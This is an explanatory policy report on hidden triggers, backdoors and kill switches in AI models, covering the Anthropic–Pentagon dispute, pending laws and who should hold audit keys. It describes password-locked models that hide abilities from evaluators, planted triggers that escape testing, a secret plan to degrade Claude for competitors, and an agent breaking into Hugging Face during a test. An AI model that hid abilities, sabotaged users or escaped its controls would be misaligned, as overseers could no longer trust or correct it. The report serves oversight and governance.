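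A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is severe for a company near the revenue threshold, which might earn $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The government could also go to court to make such a company comply.

The bill might not have covered a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it. An agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. A lawyer could argue that an agent attacking another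 company's computers is no longer in a test, but the second exclusion might still apply because the model was unreleased.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce the bill, though by then he will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and his party will have the majority.

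### Could Anthropic switch off Claude at the Pentagon?

The AI Kill Switch Act is based on the assumption that a developer should be able to shut down its model, but the Pentagon treated that ability as a threat in its dispute with Anthropic.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits on Claude, which barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, then wrote a memo justifying the designation, in which he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

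Anthropic disputed this in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. After Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The version for national security customers records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't intervene. To change anything, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving.

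Even the two disputed limits were only terms in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Michael had some reasons for concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. But before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

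The government's conduct also fits poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Days before announcing the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

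This evidence answers the question of remote control about as well as a court record can, but it leaves open whether a model could contain a hidden trigger, because a trigger in the weights needs no connection to the developer. Anyone who could get the right words into the model's input, perhaps through a document it was asked to read, could activate it. The Pentagon's tests use prompts that imitate real tasks, which are unlikely to include a rare trigger phrase. The government could have made this argument, but Lin found nothing in the record explaining why testing would be inadequate. No public evidence shows that the military's version of Claude contains such a trigger, and the same uncertainty about hidden triggers applies to every other supplier's model.

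### A second court and a broader law

Anthropic lost a parallel case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions.

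The two courts applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The Washington court applied a 2018 law with a wider definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read it to cover the risk that any person, with or without a bad motive, might manipulate a product so as to deny its function.

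Anthropic told the Washington court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using systems "trapped in amber". On this argument, the risk lies in the next update rather than in a secret switch. A customer who needs new versions does depend on the developer's future choices, but every AI supplier has that power over its customers, and the Pentagon can test a new version and refuse it.

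AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that a company can't become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This argument is stronger than the one about backdoors, but it concerns the contract's terms. The Pentagon could have acted on it by choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

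On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The Washington designation stands in the meantime.

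### What China asked NVIDIA

China had raised a similar suspicion about hardware a year earlier. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts, whom it did not name, considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

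NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, it published a post opposing kill switches in any chip.

Customers can't easily check a denial like this, and NVIDIA stood to lose a lot of sales. But the regulator's argument rested largely on what American politicians wanted chips to do in future. A proposal for a built-in control can therefore make customers distrust a company before anyone has built the control. Software companies had the same worry about foreign buyers during the escrow dispute.

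### What existing laws let outsiders see

The EU's AI Act gives a government the clearest right to inspect a model. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

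How useful this would be against a hidden trigger depends on the access the Commission requests, since finding a password-locked ability may require fine-tuning the model. The wording seems broad enough to include fine-tuning but doesn't mention it.

The AI Act also requires providers to document a model's training methods and key design choices. A deliberately planted trigger is fairly clearly a design choice, so leaving it out could make the documentation incomplete. Providers give this documentation to the authorities on request, but most of it isn't public.

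California's SB 53 relies on publication instead. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, along with a report on each new model. They must disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and the person most likely to expose a dangerous trigger might be an engineer who knew about it.

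New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

Congress could add to these state laws or override them. As Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's 19 November outline of a revised version would keep state laws that offer more protection.

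Two other proposals would give the federal government a larger role. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could look at a company's training data, where a planted trigger is much easier to find than in the weights.

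### Would any of these rules reach a hidden trigger?

The AI Kill Switch Act, the EU's AI Act and SB 53 don't require hidden triggers, forbid them or specifically require companies to disclose them. For the other texts, a safer statement is that their main duties are general ones, which might reach a trigger indirectly:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Duty most likely to reach a hidden trigger |
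|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Documenting design choices and giving the Commission access |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not misleading the public about catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Reporting a system that hides an ability from monitoring |
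| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Getting approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admitting government evaluators |

The incident rules mostly treat the developer as the victim of the model's misbehaviour, so they are poorly suited to mechanisms that the developer planted. One kind of reportable incident under SB 53 is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, but a model with a secret loyalty that the developer planted is not deceiving its developer. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but a planted trigger produces actions that somebody intended.

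The AI Kill Switch Act has the same problem and another. Its ground about concealment would not cover a password-locked model that hides an ability from safety evaluators during structured testing, because the bill excludes anything that happens then, which is when a developer would most want to hide the ability. If the model also hid the ability from monitoring in normal use, the company could argue that the ground still didn't apply, because the bill refers to concealment by the technology and the company had done the concealing itself.

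SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is more promising because it includes a model evading the control of its developer *or user*. A trigger that let the developer take control of a model away from its users could fit those words. But the definition only covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a trigger that quietly favoured one company's products.

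Ordinary consumer law may be more useful for smaller abuses. US law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company would take a legal risk if it promised customers a model without backdoors and then sold them one with a backdoor. It would be in a stronger legal position if it had made no such promise.

Supply chain law may reach furthest, at least for models sold to the US government. The Washington court reads the law as applying regardless of the developer's motive, so a defensive trigger that made a model refuse certain military tasks could justify excluding the supplier even if the trigger's only purpose was safety. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would limit the law to subversive and deceptive acts and would not apply it to "honest and upfront enforcement" of a supplier's restrictions. Under her reading, the case could depend on whether the developer had told the Pentagon about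 the trigger.

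## Who should hold the key?

An independent evaluator should probably hold an audit key, provided that a public body can require the audit. Whoever runs the model has to hold a defensive trigger, because the trigger must go into every request. The owner should hold the secret behind an ownership mark. For dangerous abilities, it is usually better not to build a secret key.

Every possible holder has weaknesses:

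| Holder | Independence | Competence | Security | Main temptation | Answers to | If it closes or is captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Highest | Already guards the weights | Hiding bad results | Courts, regulators, customers | A buyer gets the key |
| Independent evaluator | Partial | High, but few staff | Smaller budget | Keeping the developer friendly | Funders, its own reputation | Another evaluator can make a new audit key |
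| Executive agency | From the developer, not from the government | Uneven | Large budget, but a prime target | Using the key for political ends | Ministers or the president, courts, legislators | Official secrecy can hide misuse |
| Legislature's technical office | From the developer and the executive | Mostly still to build | Untested | Party politics | Legislators, and through them voters | Legislators can abolish it |
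| Several together | Depends on who controls them | Mixed | Best against theft | Leaving the checking to the others | Unclear | The rest can carry on, if the rules allow |

Building no mechanism avoids all of these weaknesses, but it also gives up whatever the mechanism would have detected or prevented.

### The developer alone

If the developer keeps the key, hardly anyone new gains the ability to misuse the model, because the developer already guards the weights, knows the model better than outsiders do and can retrain it. There is also little doubt about who was responsible if something goes wrong.

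If the developer held an audit key, however, it would be checking itself when a bad result could be extremely expensive. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. If a worrying audit lowered that valuation by 1%, the owners would lose more than $20 billion.

The developer could avoid such a loss without lying, by running fewer audits, choosing easier test conversations or dismissing an alarm as false. If misconduct is rare, most alarms from something like Dietz and colleagues' honest persona would be false, so the people dismissing them might believe they were right.

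A developer might also use a hidden control to protect its business. In June 2026, Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 perform worse for researchers using it to develop frontier AI, in ways they couldn't see. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes this as effectively sabotaging people who tried to train competing models, which Anthropic's terms forbid. Anthropic then changed course. Nothing suggests that the plan relied on a trigger in the weights, but a trigger could have the same effect. People could object to the plan because Anthropic had described it, but they couldn't have objected to a secret trigger.

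A key held by the developer can also pass to someone with different intentions. If the company is sold or goes bankrupt, the new owner gets the key along with the model, and may not have made any of the old owner's promises.

### What outside evaluators can do now

Outside evaluators have recently gained some of the access that the holder of an audit key would need. The published terms show how much developers currently let outsiders do, but they don't mention a hidden key, and no public evidence suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has given one to any evaluator.

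Anthropic offers the broadest access. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

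METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, which include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. The report examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories in its October announcement. METR could still disclose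 that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended on it.

Similar redactions after an audit with a key could leave the public knowing that a model had confessed to something, but not what.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
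- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal activity, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

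Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce but covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also tell the public which access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

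*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of an unusual restriction in its terms. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has not kept that pledge, though he welcomes the programme because the company set it up voluntarily. Many safety researchers also think the programme falls short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce doesn't describe its access as comparable to an employee's.

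### Would these terms be enough for an audit key?

To make an adapter like the honest persona, an evaluator has to fine-tune the model, which requires more access than OpenAI has publicly offered. Transluce is allowed to use some of its own tools, and METR is allowed to experiment on saved versions of a model, but neither description of their access clearly includes training a new component. METR may have better access at Anthropic, if the risk teams' tools allow fine-tuning.

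An auditor's assignment matters as much as its access. Apollo will look for models that work against their developer's intentions, so its review would probably not cover a trigger that OpenAI planted deliberately. Several of the laws and bills on AI incidents have the same gap. An agreement over an audit key would need to explicitly require the auditor to ask whether the developer had built anything undisclosed into the model.

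Apollo's restriction on employee discussions could also matter here. If an engineer mentioned a secret trigger over lunch and OpenAI refused to confirm that it existed, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. But it could not publish what the engineer had said without other evidence, which an audit key might provide.

Training a new adapter only after the model is finished stops the developer from preparing for it, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and Apollo says that the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. The key holder should therefore be able to audit several versions during training, with a new adapter each time, and keep those adapters away from the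 people training the model.

The developer may also want time to repair a fault before the public hears about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that allowing this time was one of the principles OpenAI published in September. A delay makes sense if publication would help someone exploit the fault. But the developer could use the time to train the model until the alarm stops, without removing its cause. The evaluator would therefore need to repeat the audit with a new adapter before accepting the repair.

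### How independent are the evaluators?

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets the financial part of this standard. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it access and tokens (credit for running their models). IT之家 reports that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and that its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

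METR's operational independence is more doubtful, since its researchers work at Anthropic on Anthropic's laptops. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that this arrangement can't provide a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

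The social ties are a problem, but they are hard to avoid in a small field where the people who can audit a model have often worked with the people who build one. An evaluator could exclude staff from audits where they have close personal ties. Gyges's point about authority is more serious for an audit key, because an adapter does nothing without the model it runs on. If Anthropic took the laptops back, METR would still have the adapter but couldn't use it.

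Dillingham and colleagues argue that once independent evaluation is normal, a company that shuts evaluators out attracts more notice and more of a backlash. That gives evaluators some protection, though less than a legal right of access would. A company could also avoid the publicity by slowly narrowing access instead of ending it.

A developer could also buy the key holder. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined the offer because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. If Goodfire had held an audit key and accepted, OpenAI would have become its own auditor. A custody agreement should therefore require the holder to give up the role if the developer buys or invests in it.

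Small evaluators also attract hackers. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

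METR also gives each secret model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's answers (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). These precautions limit the damage from a careless remark or a break-in. They would probably be enough for an audit adapter, but a password that unlocked help with biological weapons would need much stronger protection.

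If an evaluator closed, another could train a new adapter. The old evaluator would only have to destroy its adapters or hand them over. Its experienced staff would be harder to replace.

### An executive agency

Dillingham and Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and their co-author Dylan Bowman make the main argument against giving this job to the executive branch. They accept that agencies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency should test for models that favour their developers or a foreign state. But they argue that the executive, which has every reason to find such models, has no comparable reason to look for ones that favour the president or a government department.

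The executive also has ways to pressure the companies. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for AI chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that a company hoping for a contract or quicker approval could bias its model without being asked.

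Their historical example is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court ruled that the White House had engaged in unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the government had coerced anyone. The case shows that officials are willing to pressure technology companies, but it doesn't establish that they broke the law.

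The government's leverage varies in strength. The four Pentagon agreements are together worth at most $800 million, a small sum next to a valuation of $2 trillion. The licensing power is a greater threat, since one Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models for everyone in June 2026. Companies can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did in the Pentagon dispute over Claude, but it has so far won in one court and lost in another.

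Dillingham and colleagues discuss who should test models, not who should hold a key, and they have no evidence that any administration has planted a secret loyalty. Their argument seems stronger when applied to keys, because an agency that only tests a model can overlook a loyalty, while one with an elicitation key or a defensive trigger can change what the model does. An agency with an audit key might use the model's reports to learn about the company's customers, or save damaging findings for a later negotiation.

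A key also outlasts the officials who wrote the rules for using it. One government might hold it responsibly for years and then lose an election to a party that wants to use it differently.

The best argument for giving the key to public bodies is that only they have legal authority and democratic accountability. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners don't need the bank's permission to be there. The European Commission can fine an AI company that refuses to cooperate with an evaluation, while METR can only publish a complaint. Voters can also remove a government that abuses its powers, but they have no say over who runs METR or Apollo.

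This reply is right about who should be able to order an audit, but it doesn't follow that the same body should hold the key. US wiretap law separates similar roles: a judge authorises the tap, and a phone company employee has to help carry it out. Similarly, a regulator could order an audit and set its scope, and an independent evaluator could make the adapter and run it. The regulator would then have to persuade or replace the evaluator before it could misuse the key.

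### Legislatures and courts

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team, which could be part of an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. They think developers might welcome it, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could reply that the team would find it.

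That seems optimistic about what testing can find, since even an inspector with full access may miss a narrow trigger. But the threat of detection can be useful even if detection isn't certain. If the team had a 30% chance of finding a planted loyalty in each model it tested, and the chances were independent, a company that planted one in each of five successive models would have an 83% chance of getting caught at least once.

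A legislature's office would be less independent when the president's party controlled both houses. A future majority could also stop funding it, perhaps just after an awkward finding. Congress stopped funding the original Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

An exchange of letters in Britain suggests that legislators will also need a firm right to see the evidence. In November 2026, the House of Commons business and technology committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. On 4 December, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

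The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His distinction is sound in principle. Anthropic's worry also has some basis, because each extra reader could leak the material, and politicians have more reasons than most people to talk to journalists. A committee with a small, vetted technical staff would have a better case for seeing such material than one that relied on its members alone.

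Judges are usually better protected from political pressure and are used to handling sealed evidence. But few could tell a faulty audit adapter from a working one, and they normally act only when somebody brings a case. A court is therefore better suited to authorising the use of a key than to holding it. Court authorisation would matter most if an auditor wanted to replay private conversations. The court could require a reason for each request and limit how many conversations the auditor read.

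### Several holders together

Splitting a key among several holders makes it harder to steal and prevents any one holder from using it alone, provided the holders are independent. The Clipper chip's two escrow agents were not independent, and three evaluators would have a similar weakness if they all depended on the same developer for access and feared losing it.

An audit adapter divides control without special cryptography. The evaluator has the adapter, the developer has the model, and neither can run the audit without the other. This protects the developer from a rogue evaluator but gives the developer a veto over its own audit. Only a legal duty to cooperate could remove that veto, because the developer would still have the model even if the adapter were split among more holders.

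Shared custody also makes it harder to work out who is to blame. Suppose a developer, an evaluator and a legislative office must all approve each use. The legislative office may assume that the evaluator has checked the technical details, and the evaluator may assume that the office's lawyers have checked the legal ones. Each holder should have a specific question to answer, such as whether the request is lawful or whether the adapter matches the version the evaluator tested.

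The rules also have to cover a holder that closes or refuses to take part. If every holder has to agree, any one of them can stop all audits. But if the others can proceed without one holder, a captured majority could push out the only honest one. A public deadline for finding a replacement would help, and the developer should have no say in the choice.

### Building no mechanism

If developers don't build a hidden access mechanism, nobody can steal or abuse the key to it. This is an especially good argument against triggers in the weights, because developers may be unable to remove them later. Such triggers are also easy to plant. Dillingham and colleagues note that a surprisingly small number of tainted training documents is enough.

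A general rule against secret triggers would also make inspections simpler. If honest developers plant triggers, an inspector who finds one has to work out whether it is an authorised safety feature, an ownership mark or an attack, and the developer can always say that it was authorised. Under the rule, honest developers would plant none, so any trigger an inspector found would be a reason for alarm, and the developer would have fewer excuses for it.

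Users also would not have to take a company's word about who can activate a hidden access mechanism in the model they depend on. Suspicion of a built-in control has already spread quickly among foreign customers.

A dishonest developer could ignore the rule, since no scanner can prove that a model is free of triggers. The rule would therefore bind mainly the companies that people have least reason to worry about. It would still be useful for punishing a company after an engineer exposed a trigger, because the company could not argue that hidden triggers were normal practice.

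How much is lost by going without a key depends on what else could do its job. A login check can replace most elicitation keys, and an outside filter can often replace a defensive trigger. An audit key is harder to replace if it reveals concealed motives that questioning and other tools miss, but the evidence that it does comes mostly from models that researchers built to test this. It would be reasonable to forbid secret triggers in released weights and still let auditors use separate adapters, which leave nothing behind in the model.

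### Different keys, different holders

For an *audit key*, the evaluator should make the adapter and keep it, the developer should provide the model and the computers, and a regulator or legislature should have the power to order the audit. The developer can also help, for example by explaining the training data or disputing a false alarm, but it shouldn't choose which results count.

The answer is different for an *elicitation key* that unlocks dangerous abilities, because its users want the abilities themselves. A developer that offers these abilities should vet each customer and control access through accounts, or run a separate model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. A government department that needs the abilities can apply like any other customer and have its own account and records, so it doesn't need a master key that works for everybody. An evaluator may also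 need temporary access, because it can't judge how dangerous a model is while the relevant abilities are locked.

If a developer builds such a lock into the weights anyway, it will probably have to hold the key itself, since legitimate users expect access at any hour. It should then at least tell evaluators that the lock exists, so that they don't test only the weak version of the model.

A *defensive trigger* has to stay with the operator, who needs it for every request. Government officials with a copy could switch the model's behaviour without the operator's knowledge if they could also get text into the model's input. It's hard to see what legitimate purpose this would serve that a public order to the operator wouldn't. The evaluator should test the model with and without the trigger, since the difference shows how much of the model's safety depends on one secret.

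The developer should hold the secret behind an *ownership mark*, because the developer is the one trying to prove a claim. False claims are a bigger danger here than conflicts of interest, so an independent registry should keep a sealed record of the secret, dated before any dispute. The registry wouldn't need access to the model or the technical skill to audit it. If the developer went out of business, whoever bought its rights could still ask a court to open the record.

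## How can abuse be prevented, and how would anyone know?

The usual precautions for protecting valuable keys can make a hidden access mechanism hard to steal and hard to use without leaving a record. They do much less to stop a developer from secretly building a second one. Outsiders can't yet confirm that a large language model contains only the mechanisms its developer has declared, so preventing this depends mostly on supervising the model's training and on employees who are willing to report what they see.

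| Control | Abuse it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Split custody | One holder stealing or misusing the key | Holders who answer to the same boss |
| Separate approval and use | An operator acting without permission | Approvers who agree to everything |
| Tamper-evident logs | Rewriting the record afterwards | Uses that nobody logged |
| Narrow scope | Turning an audit key on customers | Misuse within the permitted purpose |
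| Expiry | Use of old keys by thieves or new owners | Triggers in weights that people have downloaded |
| Notice after use | Secret use against particular people | Holders who never send the notice |
| Whistleblower protection | Schemes that leave no trace in the logs | Schemes that very few people know about |
| Penalties | Abuse that would otherwise pay | Abuse that nobody discovers |

### How the internet guards its root key

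The internet's domain name system (DNS) has unusually well-documented safeguards for a valuable key. DNS turns names such as wikipedia.org into the numerical addresses computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. Each signature depends on another above it, in a chain that ends at a single root key. Someone who stole the private half of that key could help forge answers that computers would accept as genuine.

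The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of ICANN, looks after the key. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside holders to take part before anyone can switch on the device that contains the key. None of the seven may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, which helps run the root. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the holders are unpaid volunteers, and IANA looks for people from a wide range of countries and cultures.

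One of these holders describes the signing ceremony in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The holders bring physical keys for the safes and boxes that store the equipment, check seals and serial numbers, and watch ICANN staff work through a script one step at a time. They never touch the root key. Anyone else can watch on a livestream. The signing device never connects to a network and can destroy the root key if it detects tampering.

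The system also separates requesting a signature from making one. CircleID (2023) explains that Verisign prepares a file of what it wants signed a month or two before each ceremony and sends it to IANA. An audit key could work similarly. A regulator would issue a written order naming the model version, purpose and dates, and an evaluator would run the audit adapter only for that purpose. Someone would have to explain any activity in the log that fell outside the order.

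Splitting a secret among several holders protects a trigger phrase less well than a root key. The signing device can use the root key without revealing it, but a trigger phrase has to appear in the model's input in readable form. After one use, it may remain in the operator's logs, where a single employee could copy it. Splitting the phrase therefore protects it mainly until its first use.

Misuse of a model is also harder to notice than misuse of the root key. Anyone can check a signature made with that key, but an audit of a model produces a confidential report, and only the person using a leaked password sees the model's answer.

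### Three holders out of five

Suppose five people each hold a part of a key, and any three of them can use it. Each has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a given year, whether through theft, bribery or their own dishonesty. The chance that this happens to three or more of them is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

There are 10 ways to pick three holders out of five and 5 ways to pick four. A single holder with the whole key would have a 5% chance of compromise, so splitting the key cuts the risk by a factor of about 40.

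The key also has to work when somebody needs it. If each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, three or more will be unavailable at once, leaving the key unusable, about 0.86% of the time. Requiring more holders makes theft less likely but makes this problem worse:

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance of compromise | Time the key is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
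| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

IANA strikes this balance differently for different jobs. Using the root key takes three of seven holders, but recovering the key that protects its backups takes five of seven. Under the assumptions above, a three-of-seven arrangement would have a 0.38% chance of compromise and be unusable 0.02% of the time. The real risk of theft should be lower, because three dishonest holders would still have to get into a guarded building. Holders of the recovery shares must also prove once a year that they still have them.

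### What the holders have in common

All these figures assume that holders are compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared weakness compromises all five at once, the total risk for the three-of-five key rises from 0.12% to about 1.11%. Halving each holder's own risk would then reduce the total only to 1.01%, so removing the shared weakness helps much more than choosing slightly more careful people.

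A shared employer is the most obvious weakness. If three of the five holders work for one company, a manager there can get the key by ordering them to hand over their parts. A shared supplier is easier to overlook. Holders who have never met may all keep their parts in the same make of safe or the same password manager, and one flaw in that product would expose every part.

If all the holders of a key are under the same government, it can compel them all with a single secret order. The root key has a similar problem. APNIC points out that both of its secure sites are in the United States, so the US government could stop foreign holders from reaching them. A key can also become unavailable if its holders depend on the same equipment and that equipment fails. A broken safe lock once delayed a root key ceremony by two days.

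A reasonable rule for a key that needs three of its five holders to use it would be that no employer, supplier, funder or government has power over more than two of them. That rule is hard to follow for an AI audit key as long as most of the best-known evaluators work in the United States or Britain.

### Keeping a record that nobody can rewrite

A log is of little use if the person it incriminates can edit it. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

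fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

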